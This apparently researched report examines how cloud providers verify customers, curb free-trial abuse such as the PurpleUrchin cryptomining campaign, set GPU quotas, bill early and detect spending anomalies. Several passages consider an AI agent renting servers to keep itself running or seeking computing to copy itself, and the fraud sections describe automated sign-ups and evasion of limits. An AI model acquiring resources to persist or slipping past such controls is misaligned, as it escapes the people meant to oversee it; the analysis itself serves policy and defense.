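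European providers sometimes cite the law as a reason for checking customers. Cloudfleet, for example, cites sanctions and NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. NIS2 requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but its rule on verifying customer data applies to domain names, not rented servers. Sanctions law in the EU and the UK forbids business with listed people and companies, so providers have a reason to compare customers' names with the lists. A customer using an invented name would pass that comparison unless the provider also checked that the name was real.

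### Proposals to identify the largest users

Most proposals for KYC at cloud providers come from concern about very powerful AI models. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, wanted the US government to know who was training such models and to stop foreign militaries from renting chips they couldn't buy. They proposed thorough checks on customers who use at least as much computing as it took to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

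1. The provider adds up each customer's chip hours, which it already records for billing, and converts them into a number of calculations.
2. It watches for customers who approach the threshold, for example at 50% and 80%, and starts the identity check before they reach it.
3. The customer supplies its registration documents, the names of its directors and the purpose of the computing. For each beneficial owner, it also gives a date of birth, nationality, home address and ID number.
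4. The provider checks this against government registers and reports customers who match a high-risk profile, for example because their funding is unclear.
5. If a customer reaches the threshold without completing the check, the provider cuts off access.

Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less computing than the threshold and the developers of the largest models use far more. They also pointed out that anyone who needs thousands of GPUs usually has to arrange this with the provider in advance.

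In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) developed this into a larger role for providers, who would also verify what AI developers tell the government and cut off those who break the rules. Their proposal would cover American developers, whom the Commerce proposal left out. They acknowledge that customers can falsify much of what providers now collect, including names, billing addresses and IP addresses, but can hardly alter the record of how many hours of computing they used. For the few largest customers, they suggest checks like those banks make on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report.

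These thresholds would miss almost every other cloud customer. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, which at $2 an hour buys 25 million GPU hours. A customer running a hundred GPUs day and night would need about 28 years to use that much. Heim and colleagues take their threshold of 10²⁶ calculations from Biden's order and estimate that reaching it requires around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. A hundred H100s would take about 148 years.

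The proposals also concentrate on training models, whereas an AI agent that rents servers to keep itself running is using an existing model, which is called inference. Egan and Heim leave inference out of their scheme. Heim and colleagues suggest that later rules might consider how widely a model is running, whether it has internet access and how far it acts without supervision. They also mention shutting down an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. But they conclude that providers can't currently block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, which customers rightly expect them not to do.

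In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine an AI model that seeks computing power to copy itself, and say that providers should make sure whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. A small customer would fall below their threshold for that check. Elsewhere they suggest combining the threshold-based check with light checks on all cloud customers under Trump's 2021 order. The light checks are the part of the scheme that matters for a reliably paying agent, but Egan and Heim don't work them out in detail.

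Even large customers could escape notice by dividing a project among several accounts or providers. Bank customers similarly split cash transactions when American banks had to report those above $10,000. Egan and Heim want providers to share information, perhaps with a cryptographic method that reveals only the customers two companies have in common. They acknowledge that competition law may hinder this.

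They also hoped that a new American register of beneficial owners would make shell companies less useful. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register, so providers can't count on much help from it.

Providers would also need a reason to comply. American banks largely ignored their reporting duty from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

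### Objections and replies

Identifying customers can become very expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. They argue that a high threshold would affect only a few customers of a few large providers, which can afford to comply. That seems right, but it wouldn't justify a rule that applied to everyone. The trade association i2Coalition points out in its response to the Commerce proposal, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), that most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses. They have fewer accounts over which to spread the cost of software, staff and legal advice.

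Identity checks may cost a provider less than the customers they drive away. At $2 per check, DigitalOcean would pay about $311,000 to identify its 155,600 customers who spend between $50 and $500 a month. If 1% of them left because of the check, and each had been spending $100 a month, DigitalOcean would lose about $1.1 million in gross profit a year.

It is also unclear how much a general rule would improve safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, acknowledged that the proposal was meant to help law enforcement request information and to make American cloud services harder for foreign attackers to use. According to Heim and colleagues, a government advisory committee had criticized broad identification of foreign customers as ineffective against cyber threats. Identification probably helps investigation more than prevention, since a determined attacker can use somebody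 else's account, but an investigator still gets a name to start from.

Companies and individuals both worry about privacy, and companies fear that providers will inspect their code, data or models. Heim and colleagues reply that providers can learn from billing records how much computing a customer uses, and could report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

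This helps individuals less, since they have to trust the provider with their identity documents and may also fear their own government or a foreign one. Heim and colleagues take the fear of governments seriously, noting that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. A provider can limit the damage from a leak by deleting passport scans after the check, though in India it would still have to keep names and addresses.

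Document checks also exclude some honest people, such as refugees without a current passport and people whose names are spelled differently on their documents and bank cards. Others have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as running a website that criticizes their government. Cloudfleet admitted that its new rule would be hardest on customers who had given no identifying details, and offered to help them individually. Providers can offer other ways to qualify, as Hetzner does with prepayment. But if a law requires a verified name, any alternative must establish one too.

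Customers and providers can also move to countries with looser rules. Several large VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their servers from India after CERT-In issued its directions. They sell privacy, so they had more reason to leave than an ordinary cloud company would.

Egan and Heim would respond by persuading other countries to adopt similar rules, and ultimately by threatening to withhold American chips. The 2026 export rule uses chips in much the same way to reach data centers abroad. This approach works when a customer needs hundreds of advanced GPUs, but one who needs only a few ordinary servers can rent them in many countries from hosts that don't need a U.S. license.

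## Limiting free trials and GPU access

Most new customers never have to show an identity document, so providers also limit what an account can use before it has paid anything. The limits are tightest on free computing, which attracts people who never intend to pay, and on GPUs, where a customer can run up a large bill within hours.

### The PurpleUrchin campaign

The best-documented abuse of free cloud resources is a campaign that researchers named PurpleUrchin. One group opened more than 130,000 accounts and used them to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing huge numbers of calculations in return for newly issued coins. Mining on rented machines normally earns less than the rent, so it makes sense only if somebody else pays. Researchers call mining on free trials freejacking.

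Morin (2022) gave the first account of the campaign in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, written for the cloud security company Sysdig. The group mostly used services that build, test and run software. These services have to run whatever code a customer supplies, and many offer some free machine time so programmers can try them. Sysdig found 2,000 accounts at Heroku, 900 at Buddy and more than 30 at GitHub. *Massive cryptomining campaign abuses free tier cloud dev resources*, a secondary report from Hong Kong's computer emergency response team (HKCERT), gives 300 for GitHub. The smaller number fits Morin's list of 42 GitHub usernames.

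Both numbers turned out to be far too low. In January 2023, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*. Unit 42 analyzed more than 250 GB of data from the operation and traced the operation back to August 2019. It found the 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them at Heroku. At the peak, in November 2022, the operation's software created three to five GitHub accounts a minute. Four a minute would produce 5,760 accounts in an uninterrupted day.

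The software filled in the sign-up form in a real browser, solved the CAPTCHA and read the confirmation email. It also connected through VPN servers around the world, so a rate limit on sign-ups from one IP address would have caught very little. Most of the early usernames followed an obvious pattern, combining "web", "app" and "linux" with long runs of the digits 8, 7 and 4, but the group later switched to randomly generated names.

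The accounts' behavior after sign-up was harder to disguise. Morin reports that the group created and used each GitHub project within a day or two, and that the projects contained only instructions to start other programs. In one version that Unit 42 examined, each project started 64 jobs. A new GitHub user rarely needs to run that many jobs at once before writing any code, so limiting simultaneous jobs for new accounts would probably have helped more than a harder CAPTCHA.

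The group also left bills unpaid, which Unit 42 calls "Play and Run". Unit 42 found unpaid balances on several accounts and inferred from them that the group had opened the accounts with false or stolen card details. One of the largest balances it saw was $190, though it suspected that others were much larger.

### Why it paid

GitHub gave each free account 2,000 minutes of machine time a month, or about 33 hours. Morin estimates that each account the group created cost GitHub $15 a month, and that free accounts at the other services cost their providers $7 to $10. To earn $137, the group would have needed several thousand free GitHub accounts. Those accounts would have used about $103,000 of computing, or about $750 for every dollar earned, at the price GitHub charges paying customers for the cheapest suitable machines.

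At $15 per account per month, $103,000 covers about 6,900 accounts, so each account earned the group roughly two cents a month. If all 130,000 accounts had run for one month at that rate, the group would have made about $2,600, and the providers would have given away between $0.9 million and $2 million at list prices. The real cost was probably lower, since some accounts must have closed early and some of the machines would have stood idle anyway.

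Earning two cents from an account is worthwhile only if opening the next one costs almost nothing, which was true once the software worked. Morin wondered whether the group had other plans, such as taking control of a small cryptocurrency by doing most of its mining, but offered no evidence that it did.

The low earnings help providers, because even a small cost per account removes the profit. The buyer of YouTube accounts described earlier paid 11 cents per account, which is more than a PurpleUrchin account would earn in five months. A one-time check that takes an honest customer one minute is a much bigger burden on somebody who needs 100,000 accounts, unless software can do it for them.

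### What providers changed

Many providers had tightened their free plans before Sysdig published its report, because PurpleUrchin wasn't the first group to mine on them. Tesfazghi writes in *How Divio Protects Against Crypto Mining Abuse* that miners and people attacking other networks had been signing up for the free plan at Divio, a web hosting company. Divio began to require a payment card. It places a $1 authorization on the card, releases it immediately, and charges the card only if the customer moves to a paid plan.

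Tesfazghi also lists changes at other companies. GitLab began to ask new free users for a card before they could use its shared machines. Docker removed automatic software builds from its free plan. GitHub required manual approval for first-time contributors' changes to a project, because miners had been submitting changes just to run them on the project's free machines. Heroku ended its free plans in November 2022, citing fraud and abuse.

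Requiring a card makes mass sign-ups harder, as at Cloudfleet, but it didn't stop PurpleUrchin, which seems to have supplied card details where it had to. It can even increase the loss, because a postpaid account with a stolen card can run up a bill beyond the free allowance, while a free account without a card can't. It is safer to require a card but still stop the service when the free credit runs out, as AWS and Google now do.

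### Free plans at AWS and Google Cloud

Until July 2025, AWS gave new customers a year of free use up to certain limits and billed them for anything beyond (AWS, 2025). New customers now get $100 of credit and can earn another $100 by trying out services. They choose between a free plan, which never produces a bill, and a paid plan, which includes the same credit but charges for further use.

| | AWS free plan | Google Cloud free trial |
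|---|---|---|
| Credit | $100 at sign-up and up to $100 more | $300 |
| Ends | After six months or when the credit runs out | After 90 days or when the credit runs out |
| What it leaves out | Services that could use up the credit quickly, and hardware purchases | GPUs, Windows servers, the marketplace and quota increases |
| What happens at the end | The account closes, with no bill | The billing account closes, with no bill |
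| Time to upgrade and recover data | 90 days | 30 days |

AWS gives half the credit only after an account completes some activities, which halves what the account can take on its first day. Software could presumably complete the activities too, but somebody would have to write and maintain it. A free-plan account automatically becomes a paid one in a few cases, such as when it joins AWS Organizations, which companies use to manage several accounts together.

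Google Cloud offers its trial only to people who have never had one and have never paid for Google Cloud, Google Maps Platform or Firebase, its service for app developers. Applicants must give a card or another payment method, and Google places a hold of up to $1 on it. Google says it uses the payment details to verify identity and reduce fraud. It also forbids cryptocurrency mining during the trial.

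A January 2025 version of Google's trial terms also limits customers to eight processor cores at once. If a core costs 4 cents an hour, eight cores would take about 39 days to use up the $300 credit, which gives Google more than a month to notice that an account is mining. With 800 cores, the credit would be gone in about nine hours.

After the trial, Google still gives every customer a small free monthly allowance, which includes one very small server but never GPUs. Google adds up the hours from all the servers of this size that a customer runs, so running ten uses up the allowance ten times as fast.

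Under these rules, one fraudulent trial costs Google at most $300 at list prices, but a thousand trials cost up to $300,000. Google can refuse a second trial only if it recognizes the applicant, so it needs the link analysis described earlier to hold each applicant to $300.

The restrictions also confuse and annoy honest customers. In *$300 Free Trial is useless without GPU Quota*, a customer complains that the trial period is running out while they wait over a weekend for a response to their request for one GPU. In *Can't create instances with GPUs*, another customer describes writing a program that tried for two days to start a GPU machine in one location after another. The error messages indicated that no machines were available, and the customer learned only from a forum reply that trial accounts can't use GPUs at all. Google already publishes this restriction, so a clearer error message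 would have saved the customer two days without revealing anything new to fraudsters.

### GPU quotas on new accounts

Customers who pay don't automatically get GPUs either. AWS measures most of its quotas for rented machines in virtual CPUs, or vCPUs, which are shares of a server's ordinary processor. It counts GPU machines this way too, and sets a separate quota for each family of machines. These are the defaults for a new account:

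| Family | Ordinary machines | Spot machines |
|---|---|---|
| P (large GPU machines, mostly for AI) | 0 | 0 |
| G and VT (smaller GPU machines, and machines for video) | 0 | 0 |
| Trn and Inf (Amazon's own AI chips) | 0 | 0 |
| X (machines with a great deal of memory) | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | 5 | 5 |

Spot machines are spare capacity that AWS sells at a discount and can take back at short notice. Their defaults come from AWS's *Spot Instance quotas*. The figures for ordinary machines come from the edition of *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* for AWS's separate European Sovereign Cloud, but customers elsewhere report the same limit. In *Unable to create an Windows-server 2022 instance with instance type G4dn.xlarge*, a customer with an hours-old account tried to start a small GPU machine and found their limit was zero vCPUs. AWS also warns that new or little-used accounts may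 get less than the published default.

Google Cloud sets its quotas by number of GPUs. A customer needs one quota for the GPU model in a particular region and a second, global quota for all GPUs. Google says that new accounts and projects have this global quota but doesn't publish its starting value. Several customers report that theirs was zero. One of them, in *Quota 'GPUS_ALL_REGIONS' exceeded*, had upgraded from the free trial expecting that to solve the problem, but still had to make a separate request.

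These are customers' forum posts, not Google's policy, and people whose requests succeed rarely write about them there. The posts show that some paying customers start at zero, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

### From a quota to a maximum bill

A quota limits how fast an account can spend, and therefore the provider's exposure. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* gives the example of a customer with a quota of eight vCPUs for the G and VT families. The customer wants three machines of a type called g4dn.xlarge, each of which has four vCPUs and one fairly small GPU. Two of them fill the quota, so AWS refuses to start the third. In general,

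maximum spend per hour = (quota ÷ vCPUs per machine, rounded down) × price per hour

AWS has long listed the g4dn.xlarge running Linux at about $0.53 an hour in Virginia, though prices differ by region and can change. At that price, the customer can spend at most $1.06 an hour on these machines, or about $763 in a 30-day month.

AWS's quotas apply separately to each region. A customer with the same quota in ten regions could run twenty machines and spend about $7,630 a month, but they would have to request an increase in each region, which gives AWS ten chances to notice. Google's global quota prevents this, because a customer with a global limit of two GPUs can run only two across all regions.

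A vCPU quota also limits spending only roughly, because machines in the same family can have very different prices. In another of AWS's examples, a customer whose quota covers two older GPU machines with 96 vCPUs each can replace them with one newer machine that has 192, without a new request. Anyone approving such a quota should work out the bill for the most expensive machine it allows, not only for the one in the application. Google's separate quotas for each GPU model avoid most of this problem.

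### How a provider decides a request

At AWS, a customer who wants GPUs goes through roughly these steps:

1. The customer chooses a region and a quota, for example the one for G and VT machines, and enters the new total. It has to cover the machines already running as well as the new ones.
2. The customer describes the intended use. AWS suggests naming the types of machine and saying whether they will run at the same time or one after another.
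3. AWS approves smaller increases automatically and sends larger ones to its support staff, according to an answer in *In general how receptive is Amazon to service quotas increase requests* that quotes AWS's guide.
4. The support staff approve the request, approve part of it or refuse it. An approved increase may take a couple of days to take effect.

AWS doesn't say what separates a small request from a large one. An answer in *Quota increase appeal*, a thread started by a hobbyist whose request had failed, suggests explaining what the work is, why it needs this type of machine, and how long and how often the machine will run. A fraudster can provide these details too, and the reviewer has few ways to check them. A description helps mainly when the reviewer can compare it with something else, such as a company website or the account's earlier use.

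Requesting a GPU quota increase is complicated enough that AWS's website for startups offers instructions for AI assistants, *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant* (Jamison, 2026). An assistant following them finds the right quota and writes the commands that request an increase, so a correctly completed request is not evidence that a person wrote it.

Google requires customers to request quota for the GPU model in each region and to make another request for the global total. Automated systems decide most requests. Google Cloud says they consider whether the resource is available and how long the customer has used Google Cloud, among other factors. It keeps the full criteria secret to prevent manipulation. Some requests go to human reviewers, who also follow criteria but can consider unusual circumstances. Google Cloud's *How to request more project quota* adds that the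 company considers previous penalties for abuse when it allocates resources.

Neither company publishes what its reviewers see. They presumably have the request, the account's bills and usage, and any record of abuse.

If a customer requests far more processor cores than they usually use, Google may require a prepayment, like those described earlier, which it credits against future charges. The amount depends on the customer's billing history, the stated use and the number of cores.

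### Refusals for lack of history

Customers most often report being refused because they haven't used the service enough. In the thread *How to increase Nvidia T4 CPUs quota for new paid users?*, one Google customer quotes a message that they were not eligible "based on your service usage history". The form limited the new value they could enter to "between 0 and 0". Another person in the thread guessed that Google looks for one or two fully paid monthly bills.

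AWS gives similar reasons. In *New account stuck at 0 TPM/RPM for all Bedrock models* (2026), a customer of Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models, had a quota of zero, although the published default was five million tokens (pieces of text) a minute. Two support requests went unanswered for 16 days. AWS later closed all five of the customer's requests, each time advising the customer to use other AWS services more and build up a consistent pattern of use over at least one billing cycle. The quota was for AI models, not GPUs, but the reasoning is probably much the same.

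This can shut out a customer who wants only GPUs, because they can't build up a history of GPU use without access to GPUs. AWS advises new customers to start with other services, use at least 90% of their existing quota before asking for more, and use free-plan benefits to increase their activity. For a startup whose only product is an AI model, this means renting ordinary servers that it may not need.

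A long billing history doesn't always get a customer a GPU. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, an independent contractor called miend wanted a single GPU of any kind for a demonstration. Google refused automatically, although the account had a long billing history and no missed payments. Its sales staff said they couldn't help because the project was personal and didn't belong to an organization. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, from 2020, another customer made an extra payment to add to their billing history and still got the reply "Insufficient billing history".

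*Vertex AI Quota Increase Blocked (Service Usage History Error)* describes a startup that had paid for everything with credits from Google's startup program. Google refused it access to an AI model because of its usage history, and the founder concluded that only cash payments count. If so, the rule makes sense as a test of whether customers pay, because paying with credits doesn't show that a card works. But Google had already picked this company for its startup program, which was useful information that the quota system didn't use.

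### Why providers set quotas

AWS and Google mostly explain quotas as a benefit to customers. AWS's *How do I increase my service quotas* says quotas help guarantee that resources are available and prevent customers from accidentally starting more machines than they need. Google says quotas protect other users from sudden spikes in demand. But in the Bedrock thread, AWS replied that quotas protect AWS as well as customers.

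Quotas do protect customers from unexpected bills, because they limit how many machines can be started by a programming mistake or by a thief who has stolen a customer's access key. This explains why customers should have to ask for a large GPU quota, but not why a provider refuses someone who has asked for one GPU and knows the price.

GPUs are also scarce. *AWS limit increase denied*, an older post, reports that AWS refused a request because of exceptional demand for GPU machines. Even with an approved quota, a customer can rent a machine only if one is available. *G4 and G5 instances not available in Sydney region for multiple days* describes a customer who had a quota and had used GPU machines for more than a week, but then couldn't start one for four days because AWS had none free. Scarcity can't fully explain the limits, though, because AWS also sets a default quota of zero for machines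 with a lot of memory and no GPU. This suggests that it worries about how much a new account could spend, too.

Neither company gives fraud as its main reason, but the factors they consider suggest that it concerns them. A provider that cared only about scarcity would have little reason to check billing history or earlier abuse, or to ask for money in advance.

A rough calculation shows how likely fraud would have to be to justify refusing a GPU. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a customer training a speech model wanted one GPU for 50 to 100 hours a month and expected to pay between $35 and $140. At the upper figures, the customer would pay $1.40 an hour and, at DigitalOcean's gross margin of 60%, bring in $84 of gross profit a month, or $1,008 a year. A fraudster with the same quota could run the GPU day and night and leave $1,008 unpaid after a month. By the break-even rule for sign-ups,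 the provider should grant the GPU unless the chance of fraud is above 50%.

Very few groups of paying customers can contain that much fraud. However, the calculation assumes that the mix of applicants stays the same. If every new account came with a GPU, groups like PurpleUrchin would open accounts by the thousand, and the share of fraud would rise quickly. Fraud is therefore a good reason for a quota of zero on the first day, but a poor reason to refuse one GPU to someone who has paid every bill for years. Those refusals seem more likely to come from scarcity or an overly simple automated rule.

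These motives have little to do with preventing harm to other people, but AWS has one default limit that addresses it directly. New machines can't send email to the public internet over port 25, which mail servers use to send mail to each other, until the customer asks AWS to remove the restriction. This doesn't inconvenience most customers, but it makes the machines much less useful to spammers, even those who pay reliably.

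### How quotas grow

AWS says it raises quotas automatically based on use, and Google Cloud says its quotas may rise as a customer's use grows over time. Google also has a tool that automatically requests an increase when a customer nears a limit, once the account has enough history for the tool to predict its needs.

For a postpaid provider, use that the customer has paid for is a much better reason to raise a quota than use alone. An account opened on January 1 with a stolen card can build up four weeks of heavy use before the first charge. Raising the quota in January would increase the provider's possible losses before the customer had paid any bills. Even a payment in February is at first only weak evidence that the card is legitimate, because many chargebacks take more than a month to arrive. A provider that waits for two paid bills before it allows GPUs will therefore catch many stolen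 cards while the account can still run only a few small servers.

Any customer who pays with their own money passes this test, and so would an AI agent that always pays. The provider's risk then depends on how fast the quota grows. Suppose it starts at one GPU, at $2 an hour, and doubles after every paid month. In the eighth month, the customer can run 128 GPUs and owe $184,320 for that month. If they always used the full quota, they would have paid for 127 GPU-months, or $182,880, over the first seven months. By defaulting in the eighth, they would get only one more GPU-month free than they had paid for. If the quota tripled each month instead, they could default on 2,187 GPU-months after paying for 1,093, so the unpaid bill would be about twice everything they had paid before.

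## Limiting spending and spotting unusual bills

Once an account is running, the provider has to decide how much unpaid use to allow and how long to keep machines on after a charge fails. It also has a reason to watch for sudden changes in spending, because a thief who takes over a good customer's account gets the quotas and credit the customer has built up.

### Charging before the month ends

A customer who runs the $2-an-hour GPU nonstop owes $200 after 100 hours, or a little over four days. If the provider charges the card each time the balance reaches $200, it makes seven charges in a 30-day month and collects the last $40 at the start of the next month. Under monthly billing, the customer would owe $1,440 by then. Charging at $200 also lets the provider discover a bad card on the fifth day instead of the thirtieth.

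Billing delays can push the debt past $200, and the GPU also keeps running while the provider waits for the customer to fix a failed payment:

exposure = threshold + dollars per hour × (hours of billing delay + hours of grace)

ClickHouse's *Payment thresholds* describes a 14-day grace period after a failed charge for customers of its hosted database. A cloud provider with the same grace period and a one-day billing delay could lose $920 on a single GPU. It could lose $72,200 on a hundred GPUs, and the $200 threshold would make almost no difference. For large accounts, shortening the grace period reduces losses much more than lowering the threshold.

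Very low thresholds can be expensive because fixed processing fees take a larger share of small payments. Gcore, a European cloud company, meters some services about every five minutes and charges the account each time it owes $4 or €4, according to its *Billing overview*. A fixed fee of 30 cents per payment would be 7.5% of a $4 charge but 0.15% of a $200 one.

Many providers therefore set a fairly low threshold for triggering a charge and raise it as the customer pays. DigitalOcean's *How to Pay Your Bill* lists five tiers, with thresholds of $25, $50, $250, $1,000 and $4,000. Customers move up by paying invoices, or immediately by prepaying. The lowest tier includes no GPUs, according to DigitalOcean's *Resource Limits for Teams and Products*. In the highest tier, one GPU at $2 an hour would not reach the threshold within a month, so DigitalOcean would in effect bill for it monthly.

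ClickHouse extends credit faster. Its threshold starts at $1,000, rises to $5,000 after the first paid invoice and reaches $10,000 after the second. ClickHouse doesn't mention a minimum size for those invoices, so a customer who had paid two small ones could apparently owe $10,000. According to *How a billing threshold works*, the GPU cloud company Nebius considers the customer's region and currency, the number of services in use, and the history of payments and use.

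### Monthly ceilings and required prepayment

A threshold determines when a customer pays, while a spending ceiling limits how much they can use at all. Google's *Billing* sets out the ceilings for the Gemini API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Google's AI models:

| Tier | What the customer needs | Monthly ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A linked billing account | $250 |
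| 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first successful payment | $2,000 |
| 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first successful payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

Most of Ant International's chargebacks arrived within 30 days, so the wait for the third tier should expose many stolen cards, though a three-day wait probably exposes few.

When an account reaches its ceiling, Google pauses the service for all the account's projects until the first of the next month. Customers can ask for a higher ceiling, and the ceiling also rises automatically when they qualify for a higher tier. If the increase doesn't take effect everywhere at once, paying customers can lose service. In *Gemini API 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED*, a customer reports that they had spent $226.97 by April 20 and paid an extra $41.30 to qualify for the second tier. One Google page then showed the new $2,000 ceiling, but another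 still put them in the first tier, and Google rejected their software's requests, saying they had exceeded the monthly cap.

OpenAI's ceilings used to rise much faster. In a September 2026 version of OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a customer who had paid $5 could use $100 a month, and one who had paid $1,000 could use $200,000. By late November, OpenAI had replaced its five paid tiers with three, called Build, Launch and Grow, and had not published dollar amounts for them.

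OpenAI's *What is prepaid billing?* explains that new customers have to pay in advance, so the ceiling of $200,000 for someone who has paid $1,000 has little to do with bad debt. A ceiling that high would be reckless for a company that bills afterwards. OpenAI says its rate limits are mainly meant to prevent misuse and overload and to share capacity fairly.

Runpod, which rents out GPUs, limits spending by the hour instead of the month. New accounts can spend up to $80 an hour, enough for 40 GPUs at $2 an hour each, and the limit rises with the account's history. An hourly limit stops a burst of spending much sooner than a monthly one, but an account that spent $80 an hour for 30 days would spend $57,600.

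Google now puts new Gemini API customers on prepayment by default. DigitalOcean bills ordinary servers monthly but requires promotional credit or a prepaid balance for running AI models on demand. This is probably because bills for AI models can grow very quickly. A customer with three servers can't spend more than three servers cost, but there is no such natural limit on spending for requests to an AI model.

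Automatic reloading weakens this protection. A customer can let the provider charge their card whenever the balance runs low, and DigitalOcean's payment page for AI services turns this on by default. The provider is still paid in advance, but if a thief uses up the credit, the next reload charges the customer for more credit that the thief can spend. Google lets customers set a monthly maximum for automatic reloads.

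### From a failed charge to deletion

DigitalOcean collects overdue bills in stages, which DigitalOcean's *Late Payments* describes:

1. If the main payment method fails, DigitalOcean tries any others on file.
2. If none works, it emails the account's owner and places a hold on the account. The customer can't create anything new, but existing machines keep running.
3. If the customer still doesn't pay, DigitalOcean emails again, turns off the machines and redirects anyone who logs in to the payment page.
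4. It may then permanently delete the machines and their data.

The hold limits DigitalOcean's losses. A customer running one GPU at $2 an hour keeps adding $48 a day to the debt but can't start 99 more. DigitalOcean doesn't publish how long each stage lasts, saying the length depends on the account. Its *Prepayment and Resource Tier Terms* also allow it to suspend an account immediately if a charge fails at the tier's threshold.

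AWS closes a suspended account if the customer doesn't pay and reinstate it within 30 days. The closure becomes permanent 60 days later and AWS deletes the content, so the customer's data should survive for about three months after the suspension. If the customer pays the whole debt by card, services usually come back within minutes.

Runpod gives prepaid customers much less time. It stops their machines when the balance reaches zero, and any machine without separate network storage permanently loses its data.

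Some failed charges come from honest customers whose card has expired or whose bank has blocked a payment. Waiting before cutting off a small account is usually worth it. A customer who spends $100 a month uses about $47 of computing in 14 days and brings in $720 of gross profit a year. If an immediate cutoff would drive away one honest customer in ten, it would cost the provider an average of $72 in gross profit a year per honest customer. On these figures, the provider should wait unless it thinks the customer is more than about 60% likely never to pay.

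### Forecasting an account's spending

Thresholds and ceilings work the same way whether or not an account's spending is unusual, so the large providers also offer tools that detect billing anomalies. AWS's tool is called Cost Anomaly Detection. Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* and Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost* describe the equivalent tools for Google Cloud and Azure.

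| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the forecast | Earlier spending, allowing for weekly and monthly patterns and growth | Earlier spending in each project | The last 60 days of use |
| Alert threshold | An amount, a percentage or both | An amount and a percentage, set automatically from the customer's use | Anything outside the range that the forecast predicts |
| Delay | Up to 24 hours | Usually within a day, sometimes longer | 36 hours after the day ends |

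Microsoft gives the most detail about its forecast. A neural network called WaveNet learns from 60 days of the customer's use and predicts the total for the day being checked. It can learn, for instance, that spending always jumps on Mondays. The network also produces a range around the prediction, and a day whose total falls outside that range counts as an anomaly.

In November 2025, AWS (2025) improved how its tool spots unusual spending. The tool used to compare the current day's spending so far with full-day totals from earlier days. It now compares the latest 24 hours with the same period on earlier days. Suppose an account steadily spends $2 an hour, or $48 a day, and at 8 a.m. a thief starts adding $5 an hour. By noon, the day's total is $44, still below the usual $48, but the total for the latest 24 hours is $68.

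Even with a good forecast, a provider can't detect unusual spending until the cost data arrive. AWS runs its detection about three times a day, on cost data that can be 24 hours old. Google Cloud's cost details usually appear within a day but can take longer, which delays both budget alerts and anomaly detection. Microsoft waits 36 hours after the end of each day so that the data are complete. If a theft began at the start of Monday, Azure would not check Monday's spending until noon on Wednesday, 60 hours later.

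Google has tried to send cost alerts sooner for AI services. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced a feature that uses early cost signals to send an alert before Google has calculated the actual costs. It covers the Gemini API and a few other services.

Anomaly detection tools also need some usage history. AWS can't detect anomalies in a service until the customer has used it for 10 days, so its detection offers little protection against someone who opens an account with a stolen card and spends heavily in the first week. Quotas and low thresholds are needed to limit that early spending.

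AWS's tool also doesn't cover products that other companies sell through its marketplace, including Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock. If a thief used a stolen account only for those products, the tool would report nothing, however large the bill. AWS advises customers to set up a separate budget alert for these charges.

### Choosing the alert threshold

If an account's daily spending averages $48 with a standard deviation of $4, most days fall between $44 and $52. The provider sends an alert when a day's spending exceeds $60, which is three standard deviations above the average.

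If a thief takes over the account and spends $900 in a day, the day's total is 213 standard deviations above the average, and almost any method would catch it. But an extra $10 a day brings the daily total to about $58, which doesn't trigger an alert.

The tool compares an account only with its own past, so a customer who spends $48 every day never triggers an alert, whether that customer is a small business, a person who has lent the account to somebody else, or an AI agent with nobody answerable for it. An account that has sent spam since it opened also looks normal, provided it sends about the same amount each day.

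Lowering the threshold would catch smaller thefts but produce more false alarms. If spending followed a bell curve, an honest account would exceed $60 about one day in 740, or once every two years. That is tolerable for one customer, but a similar rule applied to the 155,600 DigitalOcean customers from the earlier examples would produce about 210 false alarms a day. Real spending probably has more unusually expensive days than a bell curve predicts, so the true number would be higher.

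Many tools also require a minimum dollar amount, so that customers don't get emails about trivial sums. For new users of its cost reports, AWS by default sends an alert only if spending is more than 40% above the forecast and the excess is over $100. The $48 account would have to spend more than $148 in a day to trigger an alert. An account that normally spends $10,000 a day would have to spend more than $14,000, because 40% of its usual spending is far more than $100.

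DoiT, which sells cost-management software, flags a service's daily cost only if it reaches $100, exceeds the usual monthly pattern and is above the forecast's upper bound. With real-time data, DoiT can also flag an unusual hour once the cost reaches $10.

Customers can adjust the thresholds at AWS and Google. At AWS, this changes only which anomalies trigger an alert. The tool still detects smaller anomalies, and customers can see them in their account.

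### Who gets the alert

All three tools warn the customer. By default, AWS emails a daily summary to the account owner's address. Google emails the customer's billing administrators about each anomaly. Azure sends a single email when it detects an anomaly, but only if someone has already created an alert.

An emailed spending warning works if the account's owner is honest, reads the email and knows what normal use looks like. A small business may not read a weekend email until Monday. If an AI agent runs both the account and its mailbox, the agent receives the warning about its own spending.

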